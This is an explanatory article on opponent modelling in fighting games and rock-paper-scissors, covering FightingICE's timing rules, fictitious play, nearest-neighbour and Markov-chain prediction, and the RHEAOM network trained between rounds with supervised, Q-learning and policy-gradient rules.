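# Opponent modelling in real-time two-player games: predicting the other player's next action during live play

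## The problem: choosing a move before seeing the opponent's

Opponent modelling in game-playing AI aims to predict what another player will do and use that prediction to play better. Nashed and Zilberstein (2022), in *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains*, define it as using prior knowledge and observations to predict an opponent's behaviour, even when the opponent's internal state is hidden. Researchers have built opponent models for chess, poker, robot soccer and commercial video games. Some predict the opponent's goal, some a style of play such as "defensive", and some only the next action. Real-time two-player games mostly call for predicting the next action, because both sides act at once and a player who waits to see the opponent's move has often already lost the exchange.

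A chess program replies to a move that is already on the board. The standard method, minimax, assumes the opponent will make the strongest possible reply and picks the move that does best against it. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace some of the early interest in opponent modelling to doubts about that assumption. Real players have biases and limited time to think, and a program that exploits those limits can do better than one that prepares for a perfect opponent. In a fighting game, the program also has to choose its move before it sees the opponent's.

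### A quarter of a second behind

Much of the evidence on live prediction comes from FightingICE, a two-dimensional fighting game that a laboratory at Ritsumeikan University built for research. The laboratory has run a competition for programs that play it since 2013. The contest changed its name after 2021, according to Ritsumeikan University's *DareFightingICE Competition* page. Thawonmas (2022) introduced the successor, which has richer sound and a track for programs that receive only audio. It is still running, and the IEEE Conference on Games' *Competitions at IEEE CoG 2026* page lists a contest for fighters driven by language models of up to 7 billion parameters.

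In the older contests, a match has three rounds against the same opponent, each lasting up to 60 seconds, and both fighters start every round with 400 hit points. The game runs at 60 frames a second, so each frame lasts 16.67 milliseconds (ms), and Ritsumeikan University's *Rules of the game* calls for a new input in every frame. If a program overruns, the platform repeats its last input and takes the extra time out of the next decision, so a program that spends 22 ms on one choice has 11.34 ms for the next.

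The platform also delays the game data it sends to each program by 15 frames, or a quarter of a second. Ritsumeikan University's *Fighting Game AI Competition* page gives two reasons for the delay: to imitate human reaction time and to make defensive play riskier. Programs that read the screen image instead of the game data can avoid it. For programs that rely on the game data, an attack that takes fewer than 15 frames to wind up can land before they receive the frame in which it began, however fast they compute.

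Players also have to commit to their moves. Yamamoto, Mizuno and colleagues (2014), in *Deduction of Fighting-Game Countermeasures Using the k-Nearest Neighbor Algorithm*, describe three stages in every attack: startup, when it cannot hit yet; active, when it can; and recovery, when the fighter waits to regain control. Once a move has begun, the player is stuck with it unless the opponent lands a hit or the player's own attack connects, which opens a short window for cancelling the rest of it into another move. The right defence depends on the attack. A crouching guard stops low attacks but not middle ones, a standing guard does not stop low attacks, and no guard stops a throw, which a fighter can escape only by being in the air. A player who guesses wrong therefore usually can't correct the mistake until the move ends.

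The last difficulty is the number of possibilities. FightingICE defines 56 actions per character. In *Genetic Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning to Develop Agents* (2025), Matera and Basile count 40 that a program can actively select. That makes 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs of own move and opponent's move, too many to simulate within one frame. A good guess about the opponent's move reduces these to 40. Prediction therefore helps the program choose the right counter and leaves it time to search for one.

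### A game with three moves

A much smaller game shows how much a prediction can help. Gingold (2006), in *From Rock, Paper, Scissors to Street Fighter II*, argued that competitive fighting games are real-time variants of rock-paper-scissors, in which a guard beats an attack, a throw beats a guard, and an attack beats a throw. The payoffs are seldom equal. Sirlin Games' *Rock, Paper, Scissors in Strategy Games* gives examples from commercial games, some of which have far more damaging reversals than others. Suppose two fighters each pick one of three moves at the same instant, and the table gives the change in hit points in the first player's favour.

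| First player ↓ / Second player → | Attack | Guard | Throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0 | −5 | +10 |
| Guard | +5 | 0 | −10 |
| Throw | −10 | +10 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player gains what the other loses. The table also serves as this game's forward model, a simulator that takes the current situation and both players' actions and returns what happens next. FightingICE provides a much larger forward model, which simulates the fight frame by frame.

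A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. Let the second player attack with probability *a*, guard with probability *g* and throw with probability *t*. The first player's average score per exchange is then

- for attack: −5*g* + 10*t*
- for guard: 5*a* − 10*t*
- for throw: −10*a* + 10*g*

The best response to a policy is the move that scores highest against it. To keep the first player from preferring any move, the second player has to make all three scores equal, and because the game is symmetric, they must all be zero. The first line then gives *g* = 2*t* and the second gives *a* = 2*t*. The probabilities must add up to one, so *t* is one fifth, and the second player attacks 40% of the time, guards 40% and throws 20%.

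When both players follow that policy, neither can gain by changing alone, so the two policies form an equilibrium. The throw does the most damage but comes up least often, because in this kind of cycle each move's share is proportional to the stake between the other two. Attack against guard has the smallest stake, at 5 points.

A player on 40/40/20 can neither win nor lose in the long run, because every policy built from these three moves scores exactly zero against it on average. An opponent who always throws, for example, still breaks even.

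An opponent who guards too much might attack 30% of the time, guard 50% and throw 20%. Against this policy, attack and guard each score −0.5 on average, and throw scores +2. A player who predicts this departure from equilibrium and throws gains two hit points per exchange on average, while a player who keeps to the equilibrium strategy still gains nothing.

A player who departs from the equilibrium can be exploited in turn. One who always throws loses 10 points an exchange as soon as the opponent switches to attacking. In game theory, a policy's exploitability is the amount it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. It is 10 for constant throwing, 2 for the over-guarder, and 0 for the equilibrium.

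Overall move frequencies can also obscure an opponent's habits. A fighter's policy normally depends on the state, the set of facts that describe the game at one moment, such as positions, hit points and energy. Suppose an opponent plays 20/60/20 at close range and 60/20/20 from further away, and spends equal time at each. The overall frequencies are 40/40/20, the same as at equilibrium. A player who keeps separate records for the two distances can throw at close range for +4 per exchange, and attack or guard from further away for +1, an average of +2.5.

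The small game exaggerates the value of prediction in one respect. All three of its moves are part of the equilibrium, so even an opponent who plays badly doesn't lose on average to the equilibrium strategy. Suppose we add a fourth move, standing idle, that loses 10 points to an attack or a throw and nothing to a guard. The equilibrium stays the same, but the equilibrium strategy now earns an average of 6 points whenever the opponent idles, without any prediction. A real fighting game has many bad moves, so a sound program will beat weak opponents without studying them. But a real fighting game also has no known table of equilibrium probabilities for the program to use. According to Nashed and Zilberstein, the usual reasons for opponent modelling include both an unknown best strategy and an opponent who deviates from a known one.

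### The working loop

Programs that predict during live play repeat the same cycle. They observe the state, record what the opponent did in it, fit a model to the records, predict the next move, and plan a response. The planner tries actions in the forward model against the predicted move and picks one. In the three-move game, it needs only the three sums above. In FightingICE, it has to run the simulator forward to make up for the delay, then search sequences of moves.

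Observing, predicting and planning happen every frame, within the 16.67 ms limit. Recording takes almost no time, since it only adds a line of data when the opponent acts. Fitting is harder to schedule because Ritsumeikan University's *Rules of the AI competition* limit each program to a single thread and 1 GB of memory, game included. A program that trains during the fight therefore has less time to plan. The same rules provide five seconds of ready time before each round, which is a good time for heavier learning.

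In *Enhanced Rolling Horizon Evolution Algorithm with Opponent Model Learning*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe RHEAOM, a program that records the opponent's states and actions throughout a round, trains its opponent model on them in the break before the next round, and clears the records when that round starts. This saves time for the planner, and they found it steadier than updating the model after every frame.

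A program that fits its model only between rounds plays the first round with a model that has learned nothing about this opponent, leaving two rounds of the match to use what it learns. Simpler methods can use each record immediately, as the 2014 program of Yamamoto and colleagues did, but they also start with no records. The rules let programs write files, so a program could in principle carry what it learned from one match to the next.

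### Explicit and implicit models

All of this assumes that the program produces a readable prediction. Albrecht and Stone define a model as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent. They call this explicit modelling and distinguish it from implicit modelling, in which the opponent's behaviour influences the program's decisions without the program producing a separate prediction.

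Both kinds of program would learn to throw against the over-guarder. An explicit program would count the opponent's moves, arrive at roughly 30/50/20, and compute that throwing scores +2. An implicit program might only keep a running average of the scores from its own attacks, guards and throws. Throws score highest, so it would throw more without estimating how often the opponent guards.

The two programs behave differently when something other than the opponent changes. Suppose a new version of the game halves throw damage to 5 points, and the opponent plays as before. The explicit program puts the new numbers into the same three sums and gets −0.5 for attack, +0.5 for guard and −0.5 for throw, so it switches to guarding immediately. The implicit program still has a high average for throws, and must lose some exchanges before that average comes down.

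Tang and colleagues chose explicit modelling on similar grounds, judging it more efficient to train, easier to explain and easier to combine with existing algorithms. Albrecht and Stone also point out that because an explicit model is separate from the planner, any planner can use it and a person can inspect it. They note that the implicit approach merges modelling with planning, which may let each benefit from the other. The implicit approach also avoids predicting things that do not affect the choice, which helps when there are many moves and little time.

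*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a weakness in one family of implicit methods, which train players with full information about everyone in the game and then have them act without it. After training, the players have no explicit mechanism for adapting to an opponent policy they did not meet in training, which matters a good deal in a three-round match against a stranger.

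### Fictitious play

The oldest explicit method is fictitious play, which George W. Brown of the RAND Corporation described in a 1949 report and published under that name in 1951. Each player counts the other's past moves, treats the resulting frequencies as the other's policy, and plays the best response to it. Both then update their counts and repeat.

If both players open the three-move game with an attack, each then guards, since that is the best response to a record of one attack. Guarding is still best after one attack and one guard, but after one attack and two guards, throwing is best, scoring 10/3 on average. After ten exchanges, with the one tie for best response going to attack, each player has attacked six times, guarded twice and thrown twice. That mix is some way from 40/40/20, but the best response to it earns only +1 per exchange, compared with +3.3 after the third exchange.

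Brown wanted a way to compute the value of a zero-sum game, meaning the average score when both sides play their equilibrium policies, and he conjectured that the process would always converge to it. Robinson (1951) proved this in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*. At every stage, each player's accumulated moves can be treated as a policy. The first player's policy guarantees a minimum score, and the second player's policy limits the first player to a maximum. The game's value lies between these bounds, and Robinson showed that the gap shrinks to zero. In the three-move game, the bounds are ±3.3 after three exchanges and ±1 after ten.

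The guarantee does not hold for every game. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, recounts that Lloyd Shapley later found a non-zero-sum game with three moves per player in which the frequencies never settle. Berger also notes that Brown had the players update in turn, while nearly everyone since has had them update at the same time. Robinson's proof covers both versions.

A program in a live match uses the procedure to choose moves for one player, not to find the value of the game. It still counts the opponent's moves and plays the best response, but it doesn't assume that the opponent is doing the same. This works against an opponent whose policy stays fixed. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) explains that in games of simultaneous moves, the estimate converges to the opponent's true frequencies by the law of large numbers, and the program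 can then exploit them.

Plain fictitious play pools the opponent's whole history into one set of move frequencies. Against an opponent who guards up close and attacks from a distance, it would eventually learn an accurate 40/40/20 split, but every move would then score zero, giving no basis for choosing among them.

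## Recording the opponent's moves and predicting by counting

A program can tell an opponent's close-range habits from its long-range ones if it records each move with the situation in which the opponent chose it. Counting the moves in these records gives a usable prediction, and several programs have won matches using only this method of prediction.

### What goes into a record

Yamamoto and colleagues recorded each attack once, as it began. Logging the opponent's action in every frame would count a 40-frame kick forty times and a 10-frame jab ten times, so the totals would overstate how often the opponent picks long moves. The fighters also move closer together or farther apart during an attack, so later frames would link the attack to distances other than the one at which the opponent chose it.

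Logging every frame makes sense when the goal is to predict what the opponent will be doing a fixed number of frames ahead, whether or not a new move has started, because that depends partly on how long moves last. Asayama, Moriyama and colleagues tried to make this kind of prediction in *Prediction of the Opponent's Position and Action in a Fighting Video Game* (2015).

Yamamoto's program records the situation as the opponent's position relative to its own fighter, with forward always positive, so an opponent 80 units in front produces the same record on either side of the screen. The 15-frame delay does little harm to the records if the action and both positions come from the same frame. It matters more when the program looks up the current situation, because the opponent has moved since the latest frame the program received. To correct for this, Asayama and colleagues assumed that the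 opponent keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed, so the predicted position is twice the latest known position minus the position 15 frames before it.

A program can also miss weaknesses in an opponent's play if it records only some of their actions. Yamamoto's program stores only attacks, so it can never predict a guard, and it would not learn from its records that the opponent in the small game guards too much and is open to throws.

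Here are twelve records from an invented opponent in that three-move game (A for attack, G for guard, T for throw), with the distance between the fighters when each move began.

| Exchange | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | G | G | A | A | G | T | A | G | A | G | T | A |
| Distance | 35 | 40 | 130 | 110 | 50 | 20 | 125 | 45 | 43 | 30 | 25 | 140 |

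The pooled tally is five attacks, five guards and two throws. With these counts, the three sums from the payoff table give +0.4 for guarding, 0 for throwing and −0.4 for attacking, so the three replies score almost the same. If the fighters stand 42 units apart, the prediction can instead use only the eight records from distances below 60, which hold five guards, two throws and one attack. On those eight, a throw scores +5 on average and the other two replies lose points. However, the cutoff of 60 was arbitrary, and a different one would have given a different tally.

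### A vote among the nearest attacks

The k-nearest-neighbour method needs no such line. It finds the *k* records closest to the current situation and predicts the most common action among them. At a distance of 42, the five nearest records are at 43, 40, 45, 35 and 50. Four are guards and one is an attack, so the method predicts a guard. With *k* = 1, it uses only the record at 43 and predicts an attack. With *k* = 11, it counts nearly every record and guard wins by only five to four, which is close to the pooled tally.

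Yamamoto's program applies the same idea to two-dimensional positions. It sorts attacks into four data sets, according to whether each fighter is on the ground or in the air, and uses only the set that matches the current situation. To decide whether to expect an attack, it counts the stored attacks within 40 units of the current relative position. If there are fewer than *k*, it makes no prediction and its fighter crouches and guards. Otherwise it predicts the most common attack among the *k* nearest, and if two or more tie, it keeps them all.

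Yamamoto's program then simulates 24 typical replies, 16 on the ground and 8 in the air, against only the predicted attack. Each simulation covers 60 frames, or one second, during which both fighters repeat their assigned action whenever they regain control. A reply's value is the damage it inflicts minus the damage the program's fighter takes, added up over the tied predictions if there are several. The program plays the reply with the highest value, or guards if that value is negative.

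Yamamoto and colleagues tested it against the top three entries of the 2013 competition, with six values of *k* and 100 matches for each setting. Under the scoring of the time, a fighter's score for a round was its share of the damage dealt, times 1,000, so 500 was an even round and 1,500 an even match. The program averaged more than 1,600 in all 18 settings. These are the scores at the best *k* for each rival:

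| Rival (2013 place) | Best *k* | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (1st) | 9 | 556.5 | 657.7 | 602.0 | 1816.2 |
| SejongAI (2nd) | 11 | 614.7 | 651.5 | 602.4 | 1868.6 |
| Kaiju (3rd) | 3 | 539.0 | 677.8 | 672.2 | 1889.0 |

The jump from the first round to the second is expected because the program starts with empty data sets. The third round is harder to explain, since the program had more records by then but still dropped about 50 points against T and SejongAI.

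Yamamoto and colleagues concluded that the best *k* depends on the opponent, and they suggested switching it during play. In the first round the best values were smaller, at 5, 9 and 1. But *k* sets both the size of the vote and how many nearby attacks the program must have seen before it predicts anything, so a large *k* means more crouching early on. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

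A rerun gives reason for caution about the exact values too. Nakagawa, Yamamoto and Thawonmas, in *Online Adjustment of the AI's Strength in a Fighting Game* (2014), ran the program at *k* = 3 against the same three rivals, again for 100 games each. It averaged 551 points a round against T, 522 against SejongAI and 632 against Kaiju, compared with about 547, 568 and 630 at the same setting in the first experiment. The T and Kaiju averages agree closely, but the SejongAI average differed by 46 points, while the gap between the best and second-best *k* was under 20 for every rival. A small *k* still looks like a solid choice against Kaiju, where the score fell by about 75 points a round between *k* = 3 and *k* = 11, but the choice between 9 and 7 against T does not look solid.

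These results don't show how much the prediction contributed, because Yamamoto and colleagues did not run their program without the predictor. A program that simulates 24 replies might beat the 2013 entries with a much cruder guess about the opponent. Asayama and colleagues did compare a fighter with and without prediction. They took T3C, a hand-scripted fighter from the 2014 competition, and added nearest-neighbour prediction of the opponent's action and the straight-line estimate of position. Against six entrants from that year, looking either 2 or 16 frames ahead, the modified fighter scored higher than the original in 11 of the 12 pairings, and seven of the gains were significant at the 5% level. Its one lower score was against Seal_Switch, a fighter that changes between several sets of rules. They reported each pairing at the best of ten values of *k*, which biases the results in the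 method's favour. Because they added both predictions together, the comparison also can't separate the effect of action prediction from that of position prediction.

### Five moves for each situation

Nearest-neighbour voting keeps every record and selects the relevant ones when it makes a prediction. In *Opponent Modeling based on Action Table for MCTS-based Fighting Game AI* (2017), Kim and Kim instead defined the situations in advance and kept only a short list of records for each.

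Kim and Kim's planner used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations and runs more simulations on the promising ones. FightingICE leaves too little time to simulate all of the opponent's 40 or so actions, so earlier programs tried five at random, which included the opponent's actual next move about one time in eight. Kim and Kim noticed that the strong programs kept repeating the same few actions. In their example data, taken from the top three programs of 2015, the five most frequent actions made up about 70% of play. They therefore replaced the random five with a list of the opponent's most frequent actions.

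They defined six situations, from three ranges of distance (under 50, 50 to 85, and 85 to 100) and whether the opponent is on the ground or in the air. Beyond 100 the program goes back to random choices. To have something to use in the first round, they ran 100 games between a randomly acting fighter and each of the 2015 top three, and took the favourites from those. The default lists for an opponent on the ground were:

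| Rank | Under 50 | 50 to 85 | 85 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kick | Kick | Kick |
| 2 | Crouching kick | Crouching kick | Strong crouching kick |
| 3 | Projectile | Projectile | Projectile |
| 4 | Forward jump with punch | Strong projectile | Forward jump with punch |
| 5 | Sliding kick | Sliding kick | Crouching kick |

When the opponent was in the air, the same five jumping attacks ranked highest at all three distances, so the six situations started with only four different lists.

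After each round the program updates the lists from the opponent's most frequent actions. If one of these actions is already on a list, it moves up one rank. Otherwise it replaces the action in fifth place. The program changes at most two entries per list each round, so that one unusual round does not replace all the earlier entries.

Kim and Kim follow the 50-to-85 list through a match against Thunder01, the 2016 winner. In round one Thunder01 mostly used the kick, which was already top of the list, and the forward jump with punch, which replaced the sliding kick. In round two it mostly used a crouching uppercut and the strong projectile. The strong projectile rose to third, and the uppercut replaced the forward jump with punch in fifth. The list therefore lost one of Thunder01's two main moves from round one, because new moves enter at the bottom and replace whatever is there. Four of the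 five entries going into the last round still came from the 2015 programs.

The program played 200 games of three rounds against each of the 2016 top three. It won 40% against Thunder01, 76% against the runner-up Ranezi, and 86% against the third-placed program, the basic MCTS fighter that the organisers distribute as a sample. Kim and Kim take the last figure as evidence that the opponent table improves MCTS, but the evidence is weaker because they did not also run their program with that table switched off. Some of the 86% may come from a second table, updated in the same way, that held the program's own frequent actions. Tang and colleagues judged the opponent table too small for complicated situations and wrote that it had brought no significant improvement, which was one of their reasons for training a neural network on the opponent's moves instead.

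### Finer situations, fewer examples

Six situations is a compromise. With more of them, each list would describe the opponent more precisely but rest on fewer records.

Dividing the records by situation can leave too few in each for a reliable estimate. Suppose the over-guarder from the small game, against whom a throw is worth +2 an exchange, starts a move every half second, which gives 120 records in a full round. With all 120 in one tally, the estimated value of a throw has a standard error of 0.8, so the estimate will almost always be positive. If the records are spread evenly over six situations, each has only 20, and the standard error rises to nearly 2. The estimate for a given situation would then be negative in about one sample in seven, and the program would wrongly avoid throwing.

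Splitting the records by situation helps when the opponent behaves differently in each one. Against the opponent who guards up close and attacks from further away, separate tallies of 60 records for each distance give a close-range throw an estimated value of +4 with a standard error of 1, which is precise enough to rely on. Kim and Kim's choice to split by distance was likely to help because the programs they had watched mostly chose their actions by distance, for instance firing projectiles from far away.

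Nearest-neighbour voting adjusts its neighbourhood to some extent. With *k* fixed, the neighbourhood shrinks as records accumulate, because the *k* nearest records get closer to the current situation. The method can still only compare what was recorded, so if the records contain only distance and an opponent's choices depend on the last two moves, voting will miss the pattern.

### Predicting from the order of moves

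Rock-paper-scissors has no distances, hit points or positions, so a program can record only what has happened so far. This makes the game a clean test of prediction from sequences. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes a memo in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a machine for a similar guessing game with two choices. The machine sorted the recent past into eight situations, according to whether the player had won each of the last two plays and whether the player had changed choice between them. For each situation, it stored whether the player changed choice on the next play. The machine chose at random until the player had repeated a pattern at least twice.

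The standard modern version predicts from the last few moves, using a Markov chain with a memory of *m* moves. The chain keeps a separate tally of what the opponent did after each possible run of *m* moves, and predicts from the tally for the latest run. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech (2019) describe this as an improvement on the plain tally, which a player can learn to exploit.

The invented record above ends with an attack. Of the four earlier attacks, one was followed by another attack and three by a guard, so a chain with a memory of one move predicts a guard. With a memory of two moves, the chain uses the last two, a throw and then an attack. That sequence occurred once before and was followed by a guard. Memories of three and four moves match only that same earlier case, and a memory of five matches nothing. Each extra move of memory triples the number of situations, to 81 with four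 moves, 243 with five and 59,049 with ten, so adding detail leaves less data per situation more quickly here than it does with distances.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, avoided having to pick one memory length by running several chains side by side, with memories of one move, two moves and so on. After each round, their program scores the move each chain would have played, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In the next round it plays the move of the chain with the highest total over the last few rounds. They call this number of rounds the focus length. In one of their examples, the one-move chain leads the four-move chain by 2 to 0 over eight rounds but trails it by 0 to 3 over the last five, so with a focus length of 5 the program plays the four-move chain's move next.

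Fifty-two students at Zhejiang University each played 300 rounds for money, knowing that they were facing a computer. Forty-one played a version with five chains and a focus length of 5, and eleven played one with ten chains and a focus length of 10. The program beat more than 95% of the students. Its average margin, wins minus losses, was 37 with five chains and 36 with ten. At best, it won 198 rounds, drew 55 and lost 47. One of the players who beat it did so by a margin of four.

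This is cleaner evidence for prediction than any of the fighting-game results. A program that played at random would average zero against everybody, with luck moving a 300-round total by about 14 either way. A consistent margin in the thirties has to come from the players' habits, and most of those seem to be in the order of their moves. On average the students chose rock 107 times, paper 96 and scissors 97, so playing paper every round would put someone only about ten ahead.

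The chains work with little data. After 20 rounds against one player, the two-move chain had 18 records for nine possible pairs. The player had followed scissors and paper with another scissors three times out of four, so the chain favoured rock after that pair. The player had not yet played paper twice in a row.

In the ten-chain version, the chain with a memory of four moves would have scored best. Across the eleven players, chains with memories of one, two, three and four moves would have averaged 25, 40, 45 and 48 points. The average then fell to 27 at seven moves, and the three longest chains would have averaged 10, 7 and 20. There are more than 6,000 possible runs of eight moves but only 300 rounds, so a long chain spends most of the match in situations that have not come up before, where it can only guess.

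The four-move chain alone would have outscored the combination on these players, 48 to 36. Wang and colleagues argue for combining chains because the best memory length varied widely between people, from one move for one player to ten for another, and a program can't know in advance which length will suit a new opponent. Switching between chains loses some rounds, though, and a total over five or ten rounds is a noisy guide to which chain is best.

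### When the counts converge

As with the tally in fictitious play, the proportions from these counts converge to a fixed opponent's true frequencies if both players see everything. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* describes a refinement for short records: before play, the program gives every possible move the same small starting count, such as one, so that a few observations don't produce a certain prediction. The invented opponent attacked in all four long-range exchanges, so raw counting would put the chance of a long-range attack at 100%. A starting count of one for each move lowers it to 5/7. The starting counts matter less as the record grows. If the game has many decision points and both players see everything, the program can keep separate counts at each one.

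Counting fails when information is hidden, because the program no longer knows which count to increase. The paper's example is Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and two players. If one player bets and the other folds, nobody sees the folded card. Suppose the bettor holds the king. The other player has folded either the queen or the jack, and the model needs an estimate of how often that player folds each. Counting only the hands in which the cards come face up would be misleading, because the opponent called in those hands and the tally would suggest that the opponent never folds.

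One established workaround is to draw a handful of candidate policies before play and weight them by how well they fit the program's observations. This can settle on the wrong answer even in rock-paper-scissors. If the opponent plays rock 80% of the time and no candidate plays it more than 50%, no weighting of them will reach 80%. The method can also fail when a correct weighting exists. In another of the paper's examples, the opponent plays all three moves equally, which is exactly the average of the three candidates. The weights still drift to one candidate, which plays 20/40/40, because it fits the observations slightly better than either of the others and the advantage compounds with every round.

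The paper's own method searches all possible policies for the most probable one. When the opponent folds without showing a hand, it counts the fold towards every hand that could have produced it. In tests on Kuhn poker against 100 randomly drawn opponents, with 3,000 hands each, the method was earning an average of 0.573 a hand by the end. The perfect response to each opponent would have earned 0.576, the methods based on candidates between 0.537 and 0.557, and the best equilibrium policy 0.173. The method's guarantee of convergence requires the program to keep making the plays that reveal the opponent's policy indefinitely, which playing the best response to the current model may not do.

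A version of this problem also occurs in fighting games, although the fighters' positions and actions are all visible after a quarter-second delay. The program only collects records in situations that the fight reaches, so if it succeeds at long range and stays there, it learns nothing more about what the opponent does up close. The counts also don't converge to the opponent's policy if that policy depends on something the program doesn't record. For example, if an opponent throws only when it has energy to spare and the program records only distance, the counts reflect an average over the energy levels that happened to occur. That average changes whenever the program's own play changes how much energy the opponent has.

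## Training a neural network on the opponent's moves between rounds

Counting methods need a person to decide in advance which situations to treat as alike, as Kim and Kim did with their six groups. A neural network can instead learn from the records how much each fact about a situation matters. For RHEAOM, Tang and colleagues trained the same small network in three ways. One version copies the opponent's habits, while the other two also consider which moves worked well for the opponent.

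### The network

The network takes 18 numbers that describe the state.

| Facts | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Hit points of each fighter | 2 |
| Energy of each fighter | 2 |
| Horizontal and vertical position of each fighter | 4 |
| Posture of each fighter (standing, crouching, in the air or down) | 8 |
| Horizontal and vertical distance between the fighters | 2 |

Tang and colleagues divide hit points, energy and positions by their maximum values, so every input lies between 0 and 1. Four inputs encode each fighter's posture, with one set to 1 and the other three to 0.

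The network has 56 outputs, one for each action in FightingICE. It scores each action by multiplying the 18 inputs by that action's weights and adding the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so an action that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times the probability. The network has no hidden layers, the intermediate layers that let larger networks combine their inputs, so it has 18 × 56 = 1,008 weights, plus 56 constants if each score includes one.

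Without a hidden layer, each input shifts the balance between two actions in the same direction regardless of the other inputs. The network can learn that an opponent guards more as the distance shrinks, or throws more as its energy rises. It can't learn to predict an opponent who attacks when both fighters are on the ground or both are in the air, but guards when only one of them is in the air. Yamamoto's four data sets would pick up that habit because they separate those cases. The same limit explains why distance is a separate input. Although it follows from the two positions, a weighted sum of them can't give the gap between the fighters regardless of which one stands on the left.

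The inputs also leave out the fighters' previous moves, so the network can't find the kind of sequence that made the rock-paper-scissors players predictable. Speeds and projectiles in flight are missing too. Matera and Basile gave their learning agents 126 inputs, including speeds, projectiles and most of the fighters' current actions.

Tang and colleagues kept the model simple for speed, because the planner uses it at every simulated step. They report that networks with hidden layers and long short-term memory networks, which carry information from one input to the next, both did worse. They give no scores for these, so the larger networks may have predicted badly or only left less time for planning. Lack of data probably played a part, since even 120 records from a full round would be few for the simple model's 1,008 weights, and a single hidden layer of 64 units would raise that number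 to about 4,700.

### The five-second break

RHEAOM begins with random weights small enough that each action starts with a probability of roughly one in 56. The weights first change in the five-second break after round one. RHEAOM clears its records when the next round starts but keeps the weights, so each later training session adjusts what the network has already learned.

Training between rounds leaves the planner more time, and Tang and colleagues also found it steadier than updating after every frame. Successive frames of a fight are nearly identical, so a model that updates on each one would tend to follow whatever the opponent did last, while a batch from the whole round averages over many situations. Waiting also suits the policy-gradient version because it scores each move by everything that happened afterwards in the round.

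The five seconds may still be a tight limit. Tang and colleagues use Adam, a standard training method, with a learning rate of 0.0001, so each step changes a weight by roughly that much at most. For one action's probability to rise from one in 56 to one in two, its score must be about four points above the rest, since *e*⁴ is about 55. With inputs between 0 and 1, that takes several thousand steps. A network this small could probably complete them in five seconds, but Tang and colleagues' list of settings does not include the number of steps. With only a few passes over the data, the model would still be close to its random starting point in round two.

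### Three training rules

The three versions of RHEAOM share the network and the schedule. They differ only in the rule that changes the weights.

RHEAOM-SL uses supervised learning. For each record, the network outputs 56 probabilities, and the loss is the cross-entropy, −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the action the opponent took. If the network gave that action a probability of 2%, the loss is 3.9; at 50% it is 0.7, and at 90% it is 0.1. Training changes the weights to reduce the total loss. If the opponent meets the same state many times, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the proportions in the records, so the network ends up with the same answer as counting. Unlike counting, it also gives predictions for states between the recorded ones.

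The other two versions use reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to maximize reward. After each step, the reward is the opponent's hit points minus the program's, divided by the 400 hit points each starts with. If the opponent has 300 left and the program has 200, the reward is +0.25. A model trained on this reward learns which moves help the opponent as well as which moves the opponent makes.

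RHEAOM-Q uses Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action in each state: the total reward the opponent can expect after taking it. Tang and colleagues train the network towards a target called the *N*-step return. With *N* = 3, it is

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + γ³*V*

Here *r*₁ to *r*₃ are the rewards over the next three steps, and the discount factor γ, slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. *V* is the network's estimate of what the opponent can still gain from the state reached after those steps; in standard Q-learning this is the value of the best action there. Training reduces the squared difference between *G* and the network's current value for the recorded action.

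Tang and colleagues include several steps of reward in each target to speed up learning. Suppose the score is level and the opponent launches a projectile that lands on the third step for 120 damage. The first two rewards are 0 and the third is +0.3. With γ = 0.9, the three-step target includes 0.24 from the hit. A one-step target includes none of it until further updates raise the value estimates for the later states. Tang and colleagues list neither the number of steps, *N*, nor γ in their settings.

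RHEAOM-PG uses policy gradient, which changes the probabilities directly. For each recorded action it takes the return *R*, the discounted sum of all rewards from that moment to the end of the round. It then adds up, over all records,

*R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded action *a* in state *s*. The symbol ∇ log π stands for the direction in which to change the weights so that this action becomes more likely. Supervised learning moves the weights along the same sum with *R* = 1 for every record. Policy gradient therefore learns more from a move with a high return, and a move with a negative return pushes the weights the other way, making that move less likely.

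### Eight kicks and a special

In FightingICE, powerful moves are rare because they use energy. The character ZEN's strongest projectile does 120 damage and uses 150 energy. ZEN's standing kick does 10 damage, uses no energy, and earns 5 when it hits. A fighter relying on that kick alone would need to land it thirty times to earn enough energy for one projectile.

In an invented example, an opponent with such a character has nine records from the same state. In eight of them, the opponent kicked, was countered and lost 40 hit points. In the ninth, it used the special and took 120 hit points from the program. With the simplifying assumptions that the score was level each time and only the next reward counts, the return is −0.1 for each kick and +0.3 for the special.

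Supervised learning ignores the returns. It settles at eight ninths for the kick, or 89%, and 11% for the special.

Policy gradient gives a different answer. Suppose for now that these are the only two moves and that the model starts at 50% for each. Each record changes the kick's score by its return times the difference between what happened (1 for a kick, 0 for a special) and the current probability of a kick. The eight kicks contribute 8 × (−0.1) × 0.5 = −0.4, and the special contributes 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15, so the kick's score falls by 0.55 units and the special's rises by 0.55. If the model starts from the supervised answer of 89% instead, the kick's score still falls by 0.36. The kick's score falls whatever the current probability, so the special's probability keeps rising towards 100% for as long as training continues.

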